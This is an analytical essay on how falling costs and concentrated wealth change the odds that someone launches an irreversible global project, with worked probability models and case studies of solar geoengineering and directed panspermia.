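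Annual output gives a better idea of this limit. The world produces about €115 trillion a year, or €14,000 per person, and private wealth is a little over five times annual output. One year's output is therefore worth about 1.6 billion times average wealth. People need most of it to live on, but a tenth of the world's output over ten years could pay for a project costing about as much as one full year's output. A project costing a hundred times as much would be impossible for now, even if everyone on Earth wanted it.

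Kahn's prices are all far below this limit. His most expensive doomsday machine would cost about $1.06 trillion in 2026 dollars, more than any individual owned in December 2026 but less than 1% of the world's annual income.

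## How the chance changes as costs fall and wealth grows

A launch can still be unlikely when a project first becomes affordable. At the affordability threshold, one person, on average, can pay for the project, and if that person's one-off willingness is 0.001, the chance of a launch is only about 0.1%. The chance becomes large once hundreds or thousands of people can pay, so the danger depends on how fast their number grows and whether protection improves in the meantime.

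### From one able person to a thousand

If large fortunes follow a Pareto distribution, a project that costs x times less than the threshold has an expected x^α people able to pay for it. Putting that number into the formula for the launch probability gives

launch probability = 1 − exp(−q × x^α)

This is a calculation from the two earlier formulas, not a published result. The table uses a tail exponent α of 1.5 and a one-off willingness q of 0.001.

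| Cost compared with the threshold | People able to pay (K) | Launch probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times higher | 0.03 | 0.003% |
| Equal | 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 times lower | 32 | 3% |
| 100 times lower | 1,000 | 63% |
| 1,000 times lower | 32,000 | almost 100% |

While qK is far below 1, each halving of the cost multiplies the chance by about 2.8, but the chance stays tiny. It later climbs from 5% to 95% as the cost falls about 15-fold, from roughly $6.7 billion to $440 million at today's average wealth. A lower willingness, q, shifts this climb to lower costs but leaves it just as steep. If q is 0.0001, the cost has to fall another 4.6-fold to produce the same chance.

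The chance of a launch would rise far more suddenly if wealth followed an exponential distribution. A 30% fall in cost would then raise the number of people able to pay from one to a thousand, and the chance from 0.1% to 63%. With a Pareto distribution and an α of 1.5, the same increase requires a 100-fold fall in cost, which leaves more time to notice it.

### How long it takes

Suppose the cost of a project falls 20% a year and wealth per person grows 2% a year. The cost relative to wealth per person then falls about 22% a year. If α is 1.5, the number of people who can afford the project grows 44% a year, doubling about every 1.9 years.

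To find when a launch becomes likely, Sotos adds up each decider's years of opportunity. If each has a yearly willingness of 0.001, an even chance of a launch takes about 693 such years. One person would need 693 years to accumulate them, but a growing group needs far fewer. If the group starts with one person and grows at a continuous rate λ, his formula gives

median years to launch = ln(1 + 0.693λ/q)/λ

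Here λ is 0.364, so the median launch comes about 15 years after the first individual can afford the project. By then about 250 people can afford it, and the chance of a launch in the following year is more than 20%.

In this example, the chance that somebody has launched is about 10% ten years after the threshold and 98% after twenty. Ten years without a launch would therefore be weak evidence that nobody wants to launch. Sotos recommends planning around the time when the chance reaches 1% or 5%, about four and eight years after the threshold here, instead of waiting for the median.

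The next table shows how the median changes with willingness and the rate at which cost falls, with wealth growth fixed at 2% and α at 1.5.

| Yearly fall in cost | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 | q = 0.0001 | q = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38 years | 103 years | 180 years | 334 years |
| 5% | 20 | 40 | 62 | 105 |
| 10% | 14 | 26 | 38 | 63 |
| 20% | 9 | 15 | 21 | 34 |
| 50% | 4 | 6 | 8 | 13 |

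When cost falls 20% a year, making everyone ten times less willing delays the median launch date by only about six years. When cost doesn't fall, the same change in willingness can delay it by more than 70 years. Efforts to make people less willing therefore delay a launch much longer if the project also stays expensive. Slowing the fall in cost from 20% to 10% a year adds about 11 years when q is 0.001, even if willingness stays the same.

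For a project whose cost falls 20% a year, the median launch comes about six years earlier with a tail exponent α of 1.3, which fits real fortunes better, than with 1.5. At the lower value, the number of people who can afford the project grows more slowly, so the median launch comes 17 years after the threshold is reached instead of 15. But the threshold is about seven times higher, so the project reaches it about eight years sooner.

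### What real cost curves look like

A steady fall of 20% a year is a convenient assumption, but actual costs can fall much faster or stall for decades. The cost of DNA sequencing, which means reading the order of the chemical units in DNA, is a well-documented example of a fast fall. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which summarises figures from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, shows that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001, $3 million in January 2008 and $500 in 2022. Wellerstein describes the steepest part as a drop from around $10 million to about $10,000 in roughly four years from the beginning of 2008. If the starting cost was DataHub's $3 million, the drop was about 300-fold instead of 1,000-fold, which is still about 76% a year.

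New machines caused much of the fall in DNA sequencing costs. NHGRI's figures switch from the older sequencing method to second-generation instruments in January 2008, according to its *Cost Categories*. Wellerstein expected the cost to reach some kind of floor eventually. The fall had slowed to about 25% a year between 2012 and May 2022, when NHGRI's series ends. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* also ends in 2022, so neither source covers later years.

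A newcomer would have to pay for more than these figures cover. NHGRI includes staff, chemicals and a share of the equipment, but leaves out developing the technology and most of the later data analysis. Since 2008 it has assumed that laboratories can compare their results with an existing human genome. Someone making a new organism would have no such reference, and would need to write DNA as well as read it.

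Falling costs can stall for decades, as the cost of reaching orbit did. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021), a paper on industry in space, gives the cost per kilogram in 2018 dollars as $895,000 in 1957 and $168,000 in 1960. Very heavy rockets brought it down to $5,200 by 1969. Experts then expected $2,200 within a few years, and one forecast for the 1980s was $400 to $600, but the average stayed at about $18,500 until about 2010.

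Orbital launches are now much cheaper. Contrary Research's *Breaking Down the Orbital Launch Market*, citing SpaceX's 2026 prospectus, gives a historical average of about $18,500 per kilogram, compared with $2,700 for the first Falcon 9 rocket and $1,400 for the larger Falcon Heavy. SpaceX claims that its new rocket, Starship, could reduce the cost by 99% or more, but Kasaboski (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship*, expects it to lower prices less than the satellite industry anticipates.

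Even when a producer's costs fall, its customers may not pay less. Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX’s Tuesday twilight Falcon 9 rocket launch sends 29 Starlink satellites* (2026) reports that the list price of a Falcon 9 flight rose from $67 million in 2022 to $74 million in 2026, and cites a report that a flight costs SpaceX about $15 million. Relative cost can therefore be about five times as high for someone who has to buy from the supplier as for an equally wealthy person who owns it.

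The table shows how much the number of people able to pay for a dangerous project would grow if its whole cost followed each of these histories, or one projection. The calculations again use 2% wealth growth and an α of 1.5.

| Cost curve | Average yearly fall | Time for K to double |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing, 2001 to January 2008 | 42% | 10 months |
| DNA sequencing, 2008 to 2012 | 76% | 4 months |
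| DNA sequencing, 2012 to May 2022 | 25% | 18 months |
| Reaching orbit, about 1970 to 2010 | none | 23 years |
| Reaching orbit, next 30 years, if flights become very frequent | 13% | 3 years |

The last row comes from *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (2023), which models a fall in cost from $2,000 to $30 per kilogram. The paper treats $30 as optimistic and dependent on an optimistic number of flights. One scenario it considers averages about eleven flights a day.

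### Wright's law and costs that stay

The number of flights matters because costs often fall with experience, not simply with time. Under Wright's law, named after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If that percentage, called the learning rate, is 20%, a unit that costs $100 will cost $80 after one doubling and $64 after two.

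*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) estimates that SpaceX's launch cost per kilogram falls by about 20% each time the total mass it has sent to orbit doubles. Starting from $1,800 per kilogram after 400 tonnes, reaching $200 would take another 370,000 tonnes, or about 1,800 Starship flights. That would take about ten years if the total doubled every year, but more than 70 if it grew 10% a year. According to the paper, $200 by the mid-2030s is plausible if demand is high enough, though the estimate depends heavily on the starting point.

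Under this law, any fall in the cost of a project that nobody has carried out must come mostly from parts that people buy for other reasons, since nobody has experience with the project itself. Nobody would seed the alga a thousand times to make it cheaper, but drug companies and hospitals might buy so many of the same instruments that the cost of seeding fell anyway. A government watching only dangerous projects would see nobody carrying one out while the tools for them became cheaper.

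A project can't cost less than the parts of it that don't get cheaper. By the same paper's estimate, the propellant for Starship would cost about $8 per kilogram sent to orbit, however many times SpaceX reused the rocket. To get near that figure, SpaceX would have to fly each rocket many times. The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* explains that the company's target of $10 to $100 per kilogram assumes a $90 million vehicle can fly 100 times. If it flew only ten times, each flight would have to cover $9 million of the construction cost instead of $900,000.

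Suppose a project has just reached the threshold and one tenth of its cost, perhaps for ships, will never fall, while the rest falls 20% a year. Falling costs can then make the project at most ten times cheaper. With a yearly willingness of 0.001 and wealth still growing 2% a year, the median launch comes about 25 years after the threshold, compared with 15 if the whole cost could fall. If half the cost can't fall, the median is about 72 years, roughly a lifetime.

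The gain depends on what the fixed part consists of. Growing wealth makes a ship with a constant price easier to afford, but wages tend to rise with wealth, so skilled labour may never become cheaper relative to what people own. If the unchanging tenth is all labour, the median rises from 25 years to about 34. Wellerstein gives the example of scientists who made living polio viruses from computerised records of their DNA, which took little money but about a decade of experience with similar problems. He thinks the need for such expertise is steadily falling, so the part of the cost that seems fixed may simply fall later than the rest.

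### When the richest pull away from the average

All these dates assume that large fortunes grow at the same rate as average wealth. If the richest person gained $500 billion and nobody else gained anything, average wealth worldwide would rise by about $61, or less than 0.1%. Relative cost would hardly change, but that person might be able to pay for a project they could not have come close to affording before.

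A change across the whole upper tail has a larger effect. Suppose inequality grows, with α falling from 1.5 to 1.3, while average wealth stays at $69,000 and the project's price stays at $92 billion, so its relative cost doesn't change. The threshold rises from about $92 billion to $660 billion, and the expected number of people able to pay for the project rises from one to about 13. With α still at 1.5, the same increase would require the project's price to fall by a factor of about 5.5, the equivalent of seven years of falling costs.

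Billionaires' wealth has grown much faster than 2% a year. If every large fortune kept growing at the World Inequality Lab's figure of 8% a year and the project's price stayed constant, the number of people able to pay for it would double every six years instead of every 23. If each of them had a 0.001 chance per year of launching the project, the median launch would come 38 years after the threshold instead of 103. Fortunes can't grow this fast indefinitely, because the rich would eventually own everything, but a few decades of such growth would substantially raise the chance of a launch.

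Some of this growth reflects expectations rather than profits. As SpaceX prepared to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.75 trillion, Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reported that it had lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion.

Technology could also reduce costs and concentrate wealth at the same time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that rapid economic growth driven by AI might shrink workers' share of income. Without redistribution, most income would then go to the owners of capital and land, who are already a small group. The same advances could make it cheaper and easier to engineer dangerous organisms. If both happened, average wealth would be a particularly poor guide to who could pay for a dangerous project.

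### Whether protection can stay ahead

The analysis so far has considered only how progress helps people who might launch a dangerous project. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, argues that defenders often benefit first. New technologies are usually expensive initially, so governments, large companies and very rich people get them before small groups do. At its peak, the American atomic bomb project used about 0.1% of the country's workers and 0.2% of its GDP. Clancy expects groups planning an attack to be small because most people don't want to harm others. Defenders can recruit openly, and thousands of people worked at each of the companies that developed mRNA vaccines against Covid-19.

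His model assumes that the stock of technological capabilities grows by a fraction g each year. Large organisations can use a new capability immediately, while small ones have to wait T years. A share s of capabilities is useful for defence and a share o for attack, and only small organisations attack. The ratio of available defensive capabilities to available offensive ones is then

s(1 + g)^T / o

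If g is 5% and T is 20 years, the delay makes this ratio about 2.7 times as high as it would be if everyone had access at once. If g is 2%, the delay makes it only 1.5 times as high. Faster science therefore helps defenders in this model, even when most discoveries favour attackers, because more new capabilities appear during the 20 years in which only large organisations have them.

Clancy also considers what happens if AI gives small groups a fraction x of the capabilities they would otherwise have to wait for. The ratio becomes

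s / (o[(1 − x)/(1 + g)^T + x])

His printed version has 1 in place of the final x, which must be a slip, because that version doesn't reduce to the original ratio when x is zero. If g is 5%, T is 20 years and x is one half, the defenders' advantage shrinks from 2.7 to about 1.5. With x at one half, it can never exceed 2 (1/x), however fast science advances.

Someone may still launch the project even when the ratio is favourable. In Clancy's model, the number of offensive capabilities that small groups can use keeps growing, and a single one that nobody can counter might be enough. The model also excludes attacks by large organisations. This is a serious omission for a project like the alga, which a government or a billionaire might release with good intentions. If the rich can carry out such a project before others can, the danger arrives sooner, and others don't gain time to prepare.

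Growing wealth may also help by making people more willing to pay for safety. Clancy reviews economic models by Jones and Aschenbrenner in which an extra dollar adds less to well-being as people get richer, while staying alive becomes more valuable. In Clancy's own utility function, a person's well-being is 2 plus the natural logarithm of their income divided by today's average income. Someone on today's average income would then accept at most about a 4.5% chance of dying in return for 10% more income, while someone ten times as rich would accept at most about 2.2%.

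The evidence is consistent with this but indirect. Health has taken a rising share of spending and of research, and the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But much of that money addresses ordinary illness and pollution, so it is weak evidence of how well governments would prepare for something that has never happened. Clancy also describes a study by Omberg and Tabarrok, which found that almost none of the measures in a 2019 index of countries' pandemic readiness predicted how well those countries did against Covid-19.

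Scientists do respond quickly once a threat is obvious. Clancy estimates that about one in 20 to 25 papers published in 2020 concerned Covid-19. He therefore takes some comfort from forecasts that humanity is more likely to survive an engineered pandemic than to be wiped out by one, because surviving one would prompt work on preventing others. Responding after the event would help little against something as irreversible as the alga.

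Forecasters expect the risk to rise and then fall. A tournament on existential risks had 170 participants, about half of them specialists and half "superforecasters" with good records on short-term questions. Clancy used their answers to calculate the yearly chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity, leaving aside futures transformed by AI or ended by other disasters. The specialists' figure rises from 0.18% before 2030 to 0.41% between 2030 and 2050, then falls to 0.13% by 2100. The superforecasters' figure rises from 0.04% to 0.06%, then falls to 0.05%. The decline fits the idea that protection eventually catches up, but Clancy doesn't know how much of it the forecasters attributed to better defences.

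For protection to outpace access, the share of attempts that get through has to shrink faster than the number of able people grows. If that number doubles every 1.9 years, the share has to halve every 1.9 years to keep the yearly risk constant. Twenty years after the threshold, defences would have to stop all but about one attempt in 1,500. With no protection at the threshold and a yearly willingness of 0.001, the total chance of a successful launch over all future time would be less than 1% if the share halved every 1.4 years. If it halved every 2.3 years, the median launch would come after about 59 years.

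These conditions are hard to meet in practice, partly because people have to accept the defences. Sotos imagines hospitals treating cancer with engineered viruses that spread easily between people. Patients might refuse a vaccine against such a virus because it would also prevent later treatment. If a million hospital workers could misuse the technique, keeping the risk below 1% over ten years would require each worker's chance of choosing to do so to be below one in a billion per year.

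Speeding up science lowers the chance of a launch only if protection speeds up too. Suppose complete protection arrives ten years after the threshold in the example with a 20% yearly fall in cost. The chance of a launch before then is about 10%. If the number of people able to launch the project grows twice as fast and protection arrives after five years, the chance drops to about 5%. Aschenbrenner's case for growing quickly through a dangerous period relies on this effect. But if that number grows twice as fast while protection still takes ten years, the chance rises to about 87%.

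*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives reason to expect such a mismatch. It argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in under ten years, while laws, treaties and human decisions would speed up much less. If relative cost fell ten times as fast as in the 15-year example, the median launch would come just over two years after the first individual could afford the project. An AI-designed vaccine might be ready by then, but a treaty that took five years to negotiate would not.

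## Solar geoengineering: within many states' means, yet not deployed

The alga is imaginary, so nobody can check whether its price would have protected the oceans. Solar geoengineering, or cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, is a real project that dozens of governments could pay for, but none has deployed it. Its leading form, stratospheric aerosol injection, would release sulphur dioxide or another material about 20 kilometres up to reflect a small fraction of sunlight back into space. Winds at that height would spread the particles around the world, so one country's aircraft could change temperatures in every other country.

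Volcanic eruptions have shown that sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere cools the planet. According to Wagner and Weitzman's *Playing God*, Mount Pinatubo put 20 million tons of it there in 1991 and cooled the world by a little under 1°F (about 0.5°C) in 1992 and 1993. The effect faded as the particles fell out of the air, so anyone who wanted lasting cooling would have to keep sending up planes to replace them.

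### What it would cost

Reynolds and Wagner (2019), in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, cite a cost of just over $30 billion for the first 15 years of a plan to halve the rate of warming. The plan starts with eight newly designed aircraft, because no existing model can carry a heavy load to the required altitude. They make about 4,000 flights in the first year and release 200,000 tons of sulphur dioxide, and the annual release then grows by 200,000 tons each year. By the fifteenth year, 95 aircraft make 60,000 flights a year and keep the planet about 0.3°C cooler than it would otherwise be.

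Developing the aircraft and preparing for the first flights would cost about $3.5 billion in 2018 dollars. Running costs would then rise from about $310 million in the first year to $4.1 billion in the fifteenth, averaging $2.25 billion a year. Sulphur makes up about 3% of running costs, and nearly all the rest pays for getting it into the stratosphere.

These figures exclude scientific monitoring of the cooling and its side effects. The entire US federal research programme on global change cost about $3 billion a year, and adding that much would raise the average annual cost to $5.25 billion. The figures also exclude compensation for people harmed by changes in rainfall and the cost of defending the aircraft against a government trying to stop them.

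If cooling grows in proportion to the amount released, 1°C of cooling would take about 10 million tons a year and cost about $14 billion. SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* (Joshua Horton, 2024) puts the cost of a large programme in the tens of billions of dollars a year. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) gives $1 billion to $10 billion a year for stopping or even reversing global warming, which looks low for a full reversal. But it estimates the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, so even if the project cost ten times as much, it would still be cheap compared with the damage it might prevent.

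### Paying every year

Unlike the alga, which costs $10 billion once, cooling the planet has to be paid for every year. A rich person could cover the yearly cost from the growth of their fortune, so the fortune needed is that cost divided by the growth rate. The next table uses two growth rates, 8% (the recent average for billionaires) and a more cautious 3%.

| Yearly cost | Fortune needed at 8% growth | Fortune needed at 3% growth |
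|---|---|---|
| $2.25 billion (slower warming) | $28 billion | $75 billion |
| $5.25 billion (the same, with monitoring) | $66 billion | $175 billion |
| $14 billion (1°C of cooling) | $175 billion | $467 billion |
| $30 billion (a costlier large programme) | $375 billion | $1 trillion |

Each of the 37 people worth more than $50 billion could in theory fund the smallest programme indefinitely if their wealth grew 8% a year, but only Elon Musk could fund the largest. At 3% growth, none of them could fund the largest.

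Reynolds and Wagner thought in 2019 that the price was still high for a billionaire and that a lone private deployer was unrealistic. The first part no longer holds, since $30 billion is now less than 4% of Musk's fortune. But they also had reasons other than price, and cite the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky, who expects governments to treat a private attempt like terrorism and stop it with police and soldiers. According to *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?*, which Harvard's Salata Institute published in November 2026, rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

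Many more states than individuals could pay for a programme. In 2017 about 50 countries had military budgets above $3 billion, and 30 had budgets above $6 billion. If money were the only constraint, K would be at least 50 for the smaller programme.

Because the programme must be paid for every year, opponents also get a new chance to stop it each year. If other countries had a 10% chance of stopping the flights in any given year, the programme would have about a 21% chance of lasting 15 years. Stopping the flights in the early years would also undo their effect, since the planet would soon return to the temperature it would have had without them. Opponents would have no such chance to stop the alga once it was in the water.

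If greenhouse gases keep building up, stopping the programme becomes more dangerous the longer it runs. A sudden end would bring decades of suppressed warming within a few years, which scientists call termination shock. A country that had opposed starting the programme might then have good reason to continue it.

### The free driver

Countries do too little to cut emissions partly because each pays the full cost of its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone else, a problem economists call free riding. Wagner and Weitzman argue that geoengineering creates the opposite problem, a "free driver" who can cheaply impose an outcome on the whole world. They cite the economist Scott Barrett and others for the estimate that offsetting a ton of carbon dioxide with reflective particles would cost pennies, while avoiding the emission costs dollars. At that price, a government frightened by floods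 or a failing monsoon could pay for geoengineering alone.

McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues (2024), in *International Climate Agreements under the Threat of Solar Geoengineering*, put the argument into a model. Each country i has a preferred amount of geoengineering, Gᵢ. It gains v for every unit up to that amount and loses f for every unit beyond it. The amount everyone receives, G, is the largest amount that any country chooses to deploy. A country's payoff from geoengineering is therefore

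vG if G is at most Gᵢ, and vGᵢ − f(G − Gᵢ) if G is larger

Suppose five countries would like 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5 degrees of cooling, and that v and f are both 1. The fifth country cools the planet by 1.5 degrees, and the other four can't reduce that by deploying less. The fifth gains 1.5 and the others lose a combined 3.6, for a total of −2.1. If all five had settled on 0.4 degrees, the total would have been +0.8. The loss arises because the countries want different temperatures, not because any of them has misjudged the evidence, as actors do in the unilateralist's curse.

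McEvoy and colleagues also assume that a country's preferred amount of geoengineering is proportional to the gap between the emission cuts the world should make and the cuts it makes. Halving that gap would lower the fifth country's preference from 1.5 degrees to 0.75. Countries that fear a free driver therefore have an extra reason to cut emissions. They call this an "anti-driver incentive", and in some cases in the model it is strong enough to prevent geoengineering without a treaty.

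Taken literally, the free-driver argument implies that the country that most wants solar geoengineering will start it once its own benefit exceeds the direct cost. Participants behaved much as the argument predicts in laboratory experiments by Abatayo and colleagues, which McEvoy and colleagues review. AI Impacts estimates that a large country could gain about $10 billion a year on balance, but no country has tried it so far.

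### Why money may not be enough

Horton has argued since 2011 that the danger of one country acting alone is largely a myth, because states depend on one another too much for any of them to sustain such a programme against the opposition of the rest. In his 2024 article, he argues that the benefits would be uncertain, take years to appear and go to the whole world, while the country responsible would quickly face sanctions, diplomatic isolation and perhaps military strikes. He thinks a powerful government that wanted cooling would look for partners first.

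Far fewer states may be able to carry out solar geoengineering than could pay for it. Parson and Ernst argue that only the most advanced states have the physical and technical capabilities for sustained deployment, according to Parker, Horton and Keith in *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means*. Barrett reached a similar conclusion in 2014, although his cost estimates had helped start the worry about unilateral action.

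*Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) examines a programme that would cool the planet by 1°C by the middle of the century. It would need a hundred or more specialised aircraft and bases in both hemispheres, since cooling only one would shift the tropical rain belt and could cause severe drought. According to the Salata Institute's *New paper*, the study concludes that only the United States and China could do this over the objections of other nations.

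| What the deployer needs | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Money for the smaller programme | About 50 states and, on paper, a few dozen individuals |
| An aerospace industry able to build a large fleet | About 10 states, on Horton's list |
| The power to cool the planet by 1°C despite opposition | The United States and China |

These requirements cut K from about 50 to 2, but some depend on the size of the programme. Eight aircraft are much easier to obtain than a hundred, and designers of experimental planes, not only companies like Boeing, have said they could develop a suitable model. A rich state without an aerospace industry might therefore buy its first fleet abroad, if the supplier's government allowed the sale. Such a programme would cool the planet by only a few hundredths of a degree in its first years. Thousands of flights a year could hardly stay secret, so other governments would have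 time to act before the programme had much effect.

Small coalitions also complicate the count. Jeffrey Nielsen (2025) lists the European Union and India among the bodies that could deploy without full global consent, though he agrees that only the United States and China could do so alone on a large scale. Parker and colleagues treat a small coalition as equivalent to a single state because, either way, a minority imposes its choice on everyone else. Horton and colleagues expect the likelihood of large-scale cooling to depend strongly on how far the United States and China agree. If both wanted it, the opposition that makes a launch unlikely would lose its two strongest members.

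Horton wrote or co-wrote much of this argument, so the papers don't independently confirm one another. The military and diplomatic part is hard to test, because nobody knows what sanctions a cooling programme would provoke. But it explains why a government might decide against a programme that looks cheap.

### A technical veto

Opponents might also be able to cancel the cooling. Parker and colleagues call this counter-geoengineering and describe two forms. One adds something that warms the planet, such as a short-lived greenhouse gas. The other removes or disables the reflective particles, perhaps by making them clump together and fall.

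The paper uses a game between two states to show how the threat could work. State A first decides whether to cool the planet, and State B then decides whether to cancel the effect. Suppose both get 0 if A does nothing. If A cools the planet and B accepts it, A gets 2 and B gets −3. If B cancels the cooling, both get −1. B prefers −1 to −3, so it would cancel the cooling. A can foresee this and prefers 0 to −1, so it doesn't start. These payoffs are illustrative, but they follow the order of preferences in the paper.

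B's threat is believable only if B would be better off cancelling the cooling than living with it. If countering the cooling lowered B's payoff to −4, B would accept the cooling and A would go ahead. B's method must also have tolerable side effects and wear off about as fast as the cooling does. Sulphur hexafluoride, a powerful greenhouse gas, stays in the atmosphere for more than 3,000 years, and Parker and colleagues compare using it to setting off a "doomsday device".

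A state that could credibly threaten to counteract solar geoengineering could veto a programme, even one that nearly every other country wanted. If two states misjudged each other's resolve, both might go ahead, one cooling the planet and the other warming it, and each might increase its efforts in the hope that the other would give up. Nobody has developed counter-geoengineering, so it can't explain why no state has deployed solar geoengineering. Ordinary political and military pressure is a better explanation.

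### Many small payers

All these obstacles apply to a large, visible programme. Reynolds and Wagner consider many people each launching small balloons instead. For $25 to $50, hobbyists can already buy a balloon that lifts 5 to 10 kilograms above 20 kilometres. Delivering sulphur dioxide this way would cost roughly $5 per kilogram, compared with $1.40 by aircraft. A hundred million balloons launched in one year, each carrying 10 kilograms, would cool the planet by about 0.1°C the next year.

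At $5 per kilogram, those balloons would cost $5 billion a year, or about $610 each if one person in every thousand worldwide contributed. In the engineering estimates behind the aircraft programme, balloons cost about $40 per kilogram, which would raise each contribution to nearly $4,900. Reynolds and Wagner note that tens of thousands of people already spend $10 to $100 a year to offset their emissions. If 50,000 of them each gave $100, they would raise $5 million, a thousandth of the $5 billion needed at the lower price.

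Lifting that much sulphur would also take more helium than the world now produces, though hydrogen might replace it. Launches would need coordination to avoid cooling the wrong places, and Reynolds and Wagner suggest that online platforms could match donors with people willing to launch. Governments could restrict sales of balloons and gas, but stopping every launch might be as hard as stopping the drug trade, especially if one government secretly paid for the balloons. A vulnerable country might pay in secret to avoid the retaliation that an open programme would bring.

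Splitting the project into millions of balloon launches removes the need for a single rich actor, but no single balloon has a noticeable effect. The alga is so dangerous because a single release can have one. With balloons, the outcome depends on how many people take part, as it does with vaccination, so a few enthusiasts can't impose geoengineering without a wealthy sponsor.

### Private ventures and government responses

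Make Sunsets, an American startup, has been trying something similar since 2022. It releases sulphur dioxide from weather balloons and sells "cooling credits". Its co-founder Luke Iseman told Noema that "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it" (*Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*). The Mexican government moved to block such experiments in response to a 2022 release over Mexico, according to ECOticias' *In 2022, a California startup released sulfur dioxide balloons over Mexico* (2026).

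Make Sunsets is willing to attempt solar geoengineering but has very little money. Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) reports the company's own unaudited figures for November 2026, the month after its first profitable one: revenue of $10,328, spending of $24,904 and cash of $527,318, enough for about 13 months. Cohen's *If You Wanted Proof the Climate Cult Is A Bunch of Folks*, a hostile commentary citing Washington Post figures, reports that the company released just over 240 pounds of sulphur dioxide in 2025. It would have to release about nine million times as much each year to cool the planet by 0.1°C.

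Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli company that three physicists founded in 2023, has far more money and a different plan. It is developing its own reflective particles and equipment to disperse and monitor them. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports that the company wants governments as customers. Its backers include Lowercarbon Capital, which led a $60 million round, and the Agnelli family's investment company, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). The $75 million Stardust has raised is about 2% of what it would cost to develop the aircraft and start the smaller programme.

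In March 2026 Stardust was planning to start outdoor experiments as early as April, according to IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026). The climate researcher Douglas MacMartin objected that the company was moving much too fast. The UN Convention on Biological Diversity imposes what IO+ calls a de facto moratorium on large-scale use, but doesn't explicitly forbid small commercial research.

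American officials have mostly been hostile. The Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from Make Sunsets in April 2025. Its head, Lee Zeldin, later called geoengineering a "terrible idea" and said a larger release would be a clearer violation of the Clean Air Act, according to The Lion's *‘Terrible idea’*. The legal risk therefore grows with the size of the release, which allows a few balloons but not a fleet. Florida, Tennessee and Louisiana have banned the practice, and a member of Congress has proposed a national ban.

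*Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) argues that states and companies increasingly pursue geoengineering technologies for strategic advantage, and that regulation has not kept up. If this is right, some governments that now refuse to deploy them may still be acquiring the means to do so.

### How much non-deployment reveals

The absence of a launch so far can set an upper limit on willingness. A reasonable year to start counting from is 2006, when, according to AI Impacts, the chemist Paul Crutzen broke a taboo on publishing research about geoengineering. The chance of 20 years without a launch is exp(−20qK), which is less than 5% if qK is above 0.15.

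| Able actors (K) | Highest yearly willingness (q) consistent with 20 years of no launch |
|---|---|
| 50 | About 0.3% |
| 10 | About 1.5% |
| 2 | About 7% |

The lack of a launch so far implies that states' average willingness is quite low if 50 of them are able to launch, but it is weak evidence about the United States and China if only those two are able. In either case, the upper limit on the total chance of a launch is about 14% a year, which is far from reassuring. If the total chance were 3.4% a year, there would be even odds of going 20 years without a launch, and also even odds of a launch in the next 20.

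The true limit is probably higher. New aircraft would take about seven years to develop, so a government that chose to launch in 2020 might still be building them. If we count only the 13 years in which a decision to launch could have led to flights by 2026, the limit rises to about 21% a year.

The calculation also treats governments as independent, but they share many of the same doubts. AI Impacts thinks large countries hold back mainly because nobody has done the outdoor experiments that would measure the risks, and opponents have repeatedly stopped such experiments. Marcus's *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* describes two cancelled projects, one in Sweden in 2021 that the Indigenous Saami people opposed, and one in California in 2024 that used sea salt to study clouds. If a company like Stardust produced convincing safety data, many governments could become more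 willing to deploy at the same time. Wagner and Weitzman expect that a single climate disaster could have the same effect.

Some people who can't afford to change the climate are clearly willing to try, as Make Sunsets shows. Among those who can afford it, willingness has been too low to produce a launch for two decades, which is evidence against the idea that somebody launches a project soon after it becomes affordable. But geoengineering is unusually easy to oppose, because it takes thousands of visible flights a year and its early effects wear off if the flights stop, whereas a single ship could release the alga before any government knew it had left port.

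## Launches into space and the very long run

One rocket could carry microbes out of the solar system, and nobody could retrieve them. Directed panspermia, the deliberate seeding of other planets with life, may soon be cheap, and people disagree about whether it would be a great good or a catastrophe. Sending self-copying machines to other galaxies is far beyond anyone's means today, but a civilisation that kept growing richer might eventually be able to do it easily.

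### What it costs to seed a planet

Sandberg, in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, expects seeding to become feasible very soon for small nations and wealthy individuals, as well as for the United States and China. Spacecraft are getting cheaper, and the cargo would be microscopic. Mautner (1997), in *Directed Panspermia. 3. Strategies and Motivations for Seeding Star-Forming Clouds*, judged that "small motivated groups or even individuals" could afford some missions. He welcomed this because it made seeding more likely. Kahn also thought a low price made a launch more likely, but he was writing about a machine he dreaded.

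In Mautner's design, a capsule 0.03 millimetres in radius holds about a million freeze-dried microbes. A solar sail, a thin reflective film that sunlight pushes along, brings it to 0.05% of the speed of light, fast enough to reach the star Fomalhaut in about 45,000 years. He estimates, from how much dust and how many meteorites the Earth collects, that one capsule in 100,000 would land on a suitable planet, so ten million capsules would deliver about a hundred. All ten million together weigh roughly a gram, so at $10,000 per kilogram he puts the launch cost at $10.

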